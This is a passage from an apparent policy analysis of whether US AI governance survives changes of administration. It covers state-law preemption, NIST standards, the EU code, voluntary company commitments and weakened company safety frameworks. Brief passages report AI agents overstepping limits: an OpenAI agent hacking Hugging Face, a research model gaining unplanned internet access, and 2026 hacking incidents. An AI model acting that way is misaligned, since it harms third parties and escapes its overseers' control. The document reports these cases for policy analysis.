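He also expected most of the legal theories to fail. The Constitution limits state laws that burden trade with other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state because it didn't favor California's own producers. The law stood even though it mostly affected farmers elsewhere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't favor local companies either. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI isn't a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a committed supporter of preemption, called the attempt to stretch the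 FCC's statute that far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The threat to withhold money looked stronger. A federal court in Rhode Island did rule in November 2025 that the Transportation Department couldn't make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But Congress took the unusual step of letting courts overturn decisions under the broadband statute only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, so states would have to find a way around that limit. Bullock also pointed out that a state could win and still wait years for its money.

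### What the order has achieved so far

In the spring of 2026, Louisiana legislators withdrew several bipartisan AI bills after hearing that administration officials opposed them and that the state's broadband money was at risk (Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026)). One bill would have regulated how insurers use AI, and another would have made employers disclose automation. "Our rural parishes need broadband," said Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican who withdrew two bills. The Commerce Department had not yet published its guidance on which laws counted as onerous, which was already weeks late. The delay may have made the threat more effective, since no legislator could be sure that a bill was safe.

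The White House has also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). That method works only on politicians who care what Trump thinks of them. Withholding federal money has a similar limit. New Mexico was still waiting for $293 million, about 43% of its broadband grant, according to News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*. That is a large sum for a poor and mostly rural state, but California and New York, the states with the frontier AI laws, can afford to lose their shares.

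The fund may also shrink. In September 2026 the Commerce Department said it would first spend part of the remaining $21 billion to connect more homes and businesses. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) cites an estimate that this could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. The steps involved could last until June 2027, and guidance on other uses of the money may not come until they are finished.

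The lawsuits have so far concerned discrimination and sexual images. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's original law. It was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department relied on equal protection rather than preemption, arguing that the law was unconstitutional partly because it exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. The court paused enforcement because a replacement law was coming, so it never ruled on the argument.

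In August the Justice Department filed a statement in a second xAI case, this one against a Minnesota law that fines apps and websites up to $500,000 for letting users "nudify" pictures of people. The department warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry but took no position on whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

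The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, almost four months late. The agency argues that a company which secretly adjusts its model's answers to satisfy a law like Colorado's may be deceiving its customers, and that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal law (FTC). The vote was 2–0, after Trump had removed both Democrats from the commission. A policy statement can't normally preempt a law by itself. Colorado's original law prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and it didn't require false answers. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* makes a similar objection.

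Colorado scaled back its law, but the commission said that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". A company operating there in 2027 may have to obey a state law that federal officials describe as a reason to suspect it of fraud, and the conflict will remain unresolved until a court rules on it.

All of this pressure rests on an executive order, so a new president could end it in January 2029 as quickly as Trump ended Biden's. Louisiana's legislators could then reintroduce a bill they withdrew in 2026. An act of Congress or court rulings against state laws would last much longer.

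### Bills that would preempt state AI laws

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the recommendations that the order had called for. Under them, Congress would preempt state laws on developers' liability and create no new AI regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the recommendations don't change the law and that state rules still apply.

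Later drafts offered more in return for preempting state laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page House draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years and place new demands on the most powerful developers (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a September Senate draft would also override state AI laws but give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, was still fighting preemption at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

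The September draft would preempt state law but let the federal government block a model, which neither California nor New York can do. That would be a good exchange for people worried about catastrophic risk, as long as the government used its new power. But the preemption would continue even if nobody enforced the federal rules. If the next president left the federal testers without staff, or told them to approve everything, the states couldn't step in, and restoring their powers would take another act of Congress.

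Congress can avoid this by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, as the Clean Air Act does for power plants and factories. It could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules in court, or make preemption lapse if the federal agency stops testing. Developers would resist all three options, since they hope to get a single national rule from the deal. The three-year freeze in the House draft is easier to undo than a permanent ban, because it ends unless Congress extends it. If Congress enacted it in early 2027, it would run until 2030, a year into the next president's term.

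## Technical standards and company commitments

Even if federal preemption stopped states from regulating AI developers, developers could still follow technical standards and make their own commitments. No president has to sign or renew either. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, a federal framework for managing AI risks stayed in use, as did a set of commitments that sixteen companies had made to Biden's White House. Both lasted fairly easily because they were voluntary.

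### How a voluntary standard gains force

A company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law, but customers, insurers and courts can still make it pay for doing so.

Customers can make technical standards binding through contracts. A bank that buys an AI system can require the seller to follow a named standard, and that obligation holds whoever is president. The federal government can put the same requirement in its own AI contracts, but those terms change more easily because each administration writes its own guidance for agencies. NIST plans to help agencies use its AI framework to carry out the White House budget office's current guidance, according to a presentation by NIST's Schlenoff.

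Insurers can refuse to cover a company that takes poor precautions, or charge it more. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid for tests of electrical equipment, and that work grew into Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies household appliances. AI insurance is much less developed. In January 2026, new standard policy wording gave American insurers the option of excluding generative AI from ordinary business liability cover, and insurers that exclude it have little reason to inspect the risks.

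Courts can use a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) suggests that NIST's draft guidelines on AI and cybersecurity could become a benchmark for regulators and people who sue companies. But following common practice isn't a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for losing barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugboat owners didn't supply radios either.

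In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and a class action in a California court accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that the agent's autonomy doesn't excuse the company, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A new president couldn't end that case. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the threat of one does little to deter a company from risking harm so great that it could never pay the damages.

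States can also give a federal standard legal weight. Texas offers companies a defense under its AI law if they discover a violation through an internal review while substantially following the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI. An administration that rewrites the guidance changes what companies must follow to qualify for that defense. A private contract can avoid this by naming a particular edition.

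### The NIST framework

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* on January 26, 2023, nine months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It divides AI risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organization sets policies and assigns responsibilities. Under "map", it works out how people will use a system and whom the system could harm. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding how to respond to the risks and keeping track of them. The framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a developer could follow every step, document a serious danger and still release the model.

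No financial regulator has adopted the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as a rule, according to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026). The framework therefore has less force than *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) suggests by calling it the "de facto operational standard" for AI governance in the United States. Data Science & Engineering Experts, which publishes guides to using the framework, does say that regulators' expectations are broadly in line with it.

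Trump's revocation of Biden's order didn't affect NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* because Congress had called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. But the act leaves the wording to NIST, and the president can tell NIST what to write. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST listed the revision among its tasks in March 2026, and the framework's page still describes the 2023 edition as "being revised", well over a year after the instruction.

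These edits would remove some of the framework's advice, such as a passage on the diversity of the teams that manage AI risks, but would leave its four functions unchanged. For long-term plans, the ease of making such edits matters more than their content. NIST can rewrite voluntary guidance without the long procedure that slows the repeal of a binding rule, so a later administration could delete advice about testing for loss of control in the same way.

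NIST has also kept adding guidance. It published a companion document on generative AI in July 2024, as Biden's order required, and the document remained available after the order's revocation. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft from CAISI (which NIST now calls CAISSI) about measuring uplift, or how much better people perform a task with a model's help. Researchers measure uplift to find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

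### What the EU code adds for American companies

Foreign law, unlike American standards, can back a voluntary document with a legal duty. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

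The act states these duties in general terms, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, describes concrete ways to meet them. Signing is optional. According to the European Commission, companies that sign can demonstrate compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies have. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 26 early signatories, and that Meta refused but still had to obey the act.

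A new American president can't cancel the requirements that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI places on how American companies organize themselves. Under the code's eighth commitment, a developer has to decide who oversees systemic risks, who is responsible for handling them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the developer also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

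Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, far more than California can under SB 53. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

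The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The EU evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Martino Lena points out that developers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, so an official who can see every test result may still be unable to say that the company should have run a different test.

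The act also applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe. It probably has much less effect on a model that a developer keeps in California and uses only to build the next one, which is the use that Amodei's proposed waiting period would cover. EU policy can change too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act, which cover high-risk uses of AI.

### The promises to Biden's White House

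In July 2023, three months before Executive Order 14110, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help people identify AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and use AI on major social problems. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

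Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each indicator in documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

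The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Scores also varied greatly by subject. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is advertising as well as a safety measure. The average score for identifying AI-generated content was 92%, but many companies got full marks partly because they didn't make audio or image models. The average was 34% for rewarding outside reports of vulnerabilities and 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

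Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company could score zero on a promise it had kept, for example if it had good reasons not to disclose its security measures. A high score doesn't prove that the promise worked, since the company might have done the same things without making it. The White House created no system for checking, so nobody outside the companies could determine whether they had kept their promises or whether the promises had changed what they did.

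Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' promises formally outlasted Biden's order. But their evidence ends twenty days before Trump revoked the order, so the scores can't show whether companies did less afterwards. In early 2025, Anthropic removed a description of the commitments from its website without announcing it, and a watchdog group noticed. Anthropic then said that it still stood by the commitments. The episode is minor, but it shows how much such promises depend on outsiders happening to notice changes.

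Company commitments that survive without monitoring still have some value. Because they were in writing, researchers could score the companies against them, and a plaintiff or journalist can quote them. But this helps least when a commitment is expensive to keep and the evidence of compliance is secret, as with protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

### A new set of promises in 2026

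Trump also turned to company commitments in September 2026, after a series of AI hacking incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give internal oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, hire independent auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

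The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue companies that break public promises, but Duball notes that Trump omitted it from his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire commissioners who bring a case he dislikes. Shareholders can also sue a publicly traded developer that misleads them about its safety practices.

The new agreement improves on the 2023 promises by including outside checks. On December 3, 2026, the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force agreed to deadlines for its four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire auditors by December 31 and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

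*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the agreement as a step toward self-regulation but says it leaves important questions open. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one because a developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. California's plan to designate independent evaluators could help, and it wouldn't end if the next president closed the task force.

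Two presidents who disagreed about most AI policy both chose voluntary commitments from companies. That makes the approach look durable, but presidents may favor it, as companies do, because it requires them to give up little.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their own rules

A company safety framework sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and the protections it needs before training or releasing a model that has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since weakened important promises.

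| Date | Company | Earlier promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Meet its own safety requirements whatever competitors did | OpenAI may relax them if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Protect the weights of models at its third safety level from theft by insiders, apart from those working for hostile states | The requirement no longer covers employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
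| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities | Anthropic promises a delay only if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

Under its revised policy, OpenAI can relax a requirement only if it first confirms that the risks have changed, says publicly that it is making an adjustment, and keeps its protections stronger than the competitor's. In the same revision, it stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers it tracks.

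Anthropic changed its insider rule eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed at the third safety level. The new wording may have been more realistic, since it is very hard to stop a determined employee with the right access. But the commitment was weak because Anthropic could change the requirement shortly before having to meet it.

The 2026 change is the most relevant to federal policy. Anthropic had hoped that its pause promise would encourage other developers to adopt similar rules and governments to make them compulsory. In February, it said that governments had moved slowly and that US federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. It also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Company promises therefore depend on elections more than they appear to. A developer may accept a burdensome rule because it expects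 the law to bind its competitors soon, then drop it when a new administration makes such a law unlikely.

Companies can also strengthen their rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now requires safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. It also reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI introduced these steps after one of its research models gained limited internet access in September 2026. The company could reverse them as quickly as it adopted them, though SB 53 requires large developers to explain any major change to their published frameworks within 30 days.

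### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

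These evaluators can see much more than Wang and colleagues, who relied on published documents. From inside a company, they can check whether the security team exists, ask why a test was canceled, and notice a new model months before its release.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but bank examiners are government employees whom the bank can't remove. No American law requires either developer to admit evaluators. Each company could presumably end its agreements or let them lapse, and the evaluators could also leave. A president has no direct power to end the agreements, which protects them from a change of party, but no president has to defend them either. The main penalty for a company that expelled its evaluators would be bad publicity. METR works inside both companies, so both arrangements would suffer if it lost its funding or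 credibility.

Governments could require such access, as Amodei proposes for the United States. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

### Three cases from energy policy

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows the risk of relying on promises that companies can easily abandon. Forty-three banks founded it in April 2021 with United Nations support and promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. Republican state officials accused the banks of breaking antitrust law and threatened to take their states' business elsewhere. Staying in the alliance exposed banks to lawsuits, and they lost very little by leaving. The six largest American banks all left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Trump had won the election but hadn't yet taken office, so the expected change in policy was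 enough. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left later in 2025, and the remaining members voted to close the alliance that October.

Carmakers' agreements with California lasted better. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed to cut their new cars' greenhouse gas emissions by about 3.7% a year through model year 2026, while the Trump administration was preparing a national rule that required only 1.5% a year. Trump's Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies but dropped it in early 2020. That August, the four and Volvo signed binding contracts with the state. The contracts helped preserve some progress until Biden's EPA adopted stricter national standards.

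In return, California agreed to treat carmakers that complied with the contracts as complying with its own stricter rules, and the companies could plan for one set of cars nationwide whoever won the 2020 presidential election. But the companies that signed sold only about 30% of new cars in the United States, and their commitments ended with the 2026 models.

A state could try similar contracts with AI developers, perhaps even after Congress had preempted its AI laws. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from regulating airlines didn't stop customers from suing over promises an airline had made voluntarily. A contract that a state negotiated by threatening stricter regulation would be harder to defend under this ruling.

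The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's self-policing body, has lasted much longer than either. Utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the heads of the other utilities, but not with the public. It has continued through all seven changes of party in the White House since 1979.

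Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) accounts for only part of this decline, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

INPO's members had strong reasons to care about each other's mistakes. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that one more serious accident could close the whole industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also requires members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a badly run plant pays more even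 if it never has an accident.

The regulator was just as important. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe report on its management, and the chairman and the president both left in 1988. INPO's criticism had far more influence once the owner had to satisfy the government before restarting its reactors.

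Frontier AI developers have fewer reasons to hold each other to safety standards than nuclear utilities did. They don't have to pay for each other's accidents, insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI at all, and no federal agency can shut down a model for failing a safety review. They do share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against all of them, and the hacking incidents of 2026 helped bring six companies to the White House. But most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so one could teach another to run a reactor safely without losing customers. An AI developer that shares its safety methods, or delays a model because of an audit, may help a competitor overtake it.

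## How a plan can allow for reversal

A plan that needs American policy to hold for twenty years will probably see some of that policy reversed. Planners can try to do the essential work before a hostile president takes office, or design the plan so that it still works after some policies are reversed.

### Finishing the work in one presidency

A four-year term leaves little time to pass a law, write a rule under it and put that rule into practice. Suppose a president who wants a binding testing rule for AI takes office in January 2029. Obama signed the Affordable Care Act 14 months after his inauguration, so a comparable AI law might pass in March 2030. If the agency then took a year to draft its rule and eleven months to finish it, the time EPA took to finish Biden's power-plant rule, the rule would be ready in February 2032. Developers would have followed it for less than a year when the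 next president took office.

The steps most worth finishing are those whose results would stay useful after a reversal. Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could begin now, such as locating AI chips, developing tamper-resistant chips whose location others can verify, and recruiting people to monitor AI. Chips built with these features keep them when the president changes, and an engineer who has tested an inspection method still knows how it works. A list of chip locations is less durable because companies keep buying and moving chips.

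Limits on training need the most upkeep. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a president left a limit unchanged for a four-year term, developers could by the end of it train models within the limit that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start (3⁴). Each later president would also have to keep updating the limit.

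### Stacking several instruments

A plan can also use several policy instruments, so that losing one doesn't end it. This helps less if the instruments tend to fail together.

A plan might use three instruments, each with a 40% chance of surviving the next presidential election, which is about the chance for a fiercely contested executive order. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 78%. But a single political shift might remove all three. If they always survive or fail together, the chance that any survives is only 40%, the same as with one instrument.

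Some plans work only if all their instruments are in place at once. An international halt might need a treaty, a statute that binds American companies, and a funded inspection agency. If each independently has a 40% chance of surviving, the chance that all three survive is 0.4³, or about 6%. The chance rises to 40% if the same political shift decides all three, so that they survive or fail together.

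The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a wave of reversals removes every instrument, and that each instrument otherwise has an independent 57% chance of surviving. Each one's overall chance of surviving is still about 40%.

| What the plan needs | Independent failures | 30% chance of a wave | All stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three | 78% | 64% | 40% |
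| All three | 6% | 13% | 40% |

A planner who wants backups should choose instruments that different people control. An executive order, CAISI's testing agreements and the government's purchasing rules all depend on the same president. California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice and a developer's contract with its insurer depend instead on state legislators, EU officials and private companies. The two groups aren't fully independent, though, since a new majority in Congress could weaken federal testing and preempt state law in the same bill.

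The surviving instrument must also be able to do what the plan needs. If the federal government lost a power to block dangerous training runs, SB 53 would still require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but nobody could stop a run. The 78% therefore applies only to tasks that any one of the three instruments could perform alone, such as making sure that some government hears about a serious accident.

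Losing one part of a policy can weaken the parts that remain. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules for the federal government's own use of AI. A 2024 memorandum added notice to the people affected, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the right to opt out. People can still appeal, but they are less likely to if they don't know that AI was involved.

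### Policies that create their own supporters

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that whether a major American reform lasts depends heavily on what happens after Congress passes it. A reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the institutions that its opponents relied on, and if companies and voters make investments that they would lose if it were reversed.

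Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and, at the end of 1984, closed the board that had controlled their fares and routes. By then airlines had reorganized their routes and new competitors had entered the market, so restoring regulation would have meant rebuilding an agency against the wishes of much of the industry. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered rates and removed many tax breaks, but it created no group with a comparably strong interest in keeping the tax code simple. Congress soon raised rates again and added new breaks.

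In a 2015 article in *Science*, Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued that governments should support clean industries before limiting carbon, because the companies that grow as a result will help to pass the limits. Governments might take a similar approach to AI by first paying for audits, secure data centers and equipment for verifying how chips are used, then making these compulsory once enough companies sell them.

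Giving a policy beneficiaries who might defend it isn't a reliable way to protect it. Republicans cut the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits even though many of the beneficiaries were in Republican districts. The approach also suits a testing requirement, which some developers may come to support, much better than a halt. The benefits of a halt are spread across everyone and consist largely of disasters that don't happen. Safety researchers and makers of monitoring equipment might defend a halt, but they would have far less money than the developers it held back.

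Supporters can also keep a policy going after it has stopped being useful. An auditing industry would have a reason to lobby for mandatory audits even if the audits found nothing.

### A proposal ready for a crisis

A disaster or near miss could create support for AI limits that doesn't exist today. Scher and colleagues want governments to have measures ready to adopt quickly when that happens.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began roughly this way. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to regulate consumer loans. The financial crisis came the next year, and in July 2010 Obama signed a law creating the bureau. But Congress cut the bureau's funding cap in 2025. A crisis can help a law pass, but the law may still be weakened after the public's attention has moved on.

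Crisis preparation holds up well under policy reversals because much of the work can happen outside government. A hostile president can't revoke a draft bill that a think tank has written. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, many of which researchers could work on under any administration.

But governments tend to respond to the danger they have just seen. Trump's 2026 order on pre-release testing followed alarm about one model's hacking ability and covered only the danger of cyberattacks. There may also be no useful warning. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a dangerous system exists, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one. Once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another.

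### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual, six-stage route to their treaty, which they call hypothetical and don't recommend as such. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and tell each other about major training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods. The treaty takes effect only in the fourth. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for building it safely.

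A reversal at an early stage does limited damage. If a new American president abandoned the second stage, China would have revealed the location and capacity of some data centers, but it wouldn't have shut anything down, and it would have learned similar facts about the United States. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of this stage, although their governments' published results included no exchange of reports.

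The main drawback of staging is delay. The proposal has no dates, but if the first three stages began now and took two years each, the treaty would take effect at the end of 2032, after two more presidential elections. Developers would keep training stronger models in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes chips harder to track. A president could also stop after any stage without breaking a promise about the next one. Staging therefore works best when the early steps are useful even if nothing follows them.

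### The UK Climate Change Act

The United Kingdom has been unusually deliberate about keeping one climate policy over several decades. The *Climate Change Act 2008* set a legal emissions target for 2050 and requires the government to set a limit, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period. An independent committee recommends targets, advises on the budgets and reports on progress, as IEA's *Climate Change Act 2008 as Amended* explains. Ministers who change the 2050 target in a way the committee didn't recommend must publish their reasons.

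If the UK had only a 2050 target, every government could leave the hard work to a later one. Carbon budgets give each government a nearer limit to plan for, and the Climate Change Committee tells the public if the government's plans fall short. Courts can enforce some of these duties. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to rewrite them.

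Only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the UK's Climate Change Act in 2008, when Labour was in power. Conservative-led governments then kept it for 14 years. In June 2019 one of them raised the target from an 80% cut in emissions below 1990 levels to net zero, and the House of Commons approved the change without a formal vote.

Matthew Lockwood, a researcher on climate politics, doubted that the Act would be so secure. In *The Political Sustainability of the 2008 Climate Change Act* (2013), he used Patashnik's framework and concluded that the Act "remains at risk". It had changed government institutions and won some business support, but not enough to withstand a serious conflict between the parties. In March 2013, after a newspaper called for repeal, Lockwood wrote in *Is the Climate Change Act safe?* that he had always thought "politics always trumps law". In *The political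 sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025), he wrote that his conclusion had looked too pessimistic for many years, until the consensus began to erode under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak.

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won a majority. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward 2025) disputes her reasons. On November 27, 2026, she made support for repeal a condition of standing as a Conservative candidate, even for sitting MPs (Self 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*). She was trying to make the promise of repeal credible, much as the Act's supporters had tried to make the promise of emissions cuts credible. Someone deciding whether to build a wind farm in Britain now has to weigh one promise against the other.

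The Commons passed the UK's latest carbon budget by 332 votes to 94 in June 2026, according to Ayes and Noes' *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*. It had accepted net zero without a formal vote exactly seven years earlier. The government's target was an 87% cut in emissions by 2042, according to The UK News' *The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut*. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported the budget, while the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it, Holder (2026) reported in *'A decisive moment'*. The Conservatives were behind both Labour and Reform in the polls in October, according to The Irish Times (2026), but Reform also opposes the current climate policy.

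A British government with a majority in the Commons can repeal almost any law. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year, and Britain has no filibuster or presidential veto. So the Act has lasted eighteen years more because the parties agreed on it than because the law protected it. Its procedures couldn't replace that agreement, but they may have helped it last by giving every government the same advice and the same timetable.

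An American version would be harder to repeal. The advisory committee may be the part most worth copying. A committee that only gave advice wouldn't enforce the law against companies, so the president might have a weaker claim to control it than to control the FTC. Congress could also put the committee in the legislative branch, like the Congressional Budget Office, whose director the president can't fire. The committee could then keep publishing its view of AI risks under a hostile president, though he could ignore it.

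### The case against making rules last

Making a rule durable is harmful if the rule is bad, and governments are writing AI rules with little evidence. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for training an AI model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that anyone can download, took about four times as much computation to train. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they chose a low number because they think setting the ceiling too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They may be right, but if they are wrong, a ceiling that is hard to change might deprive people of useful medicines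 and technology for decades.

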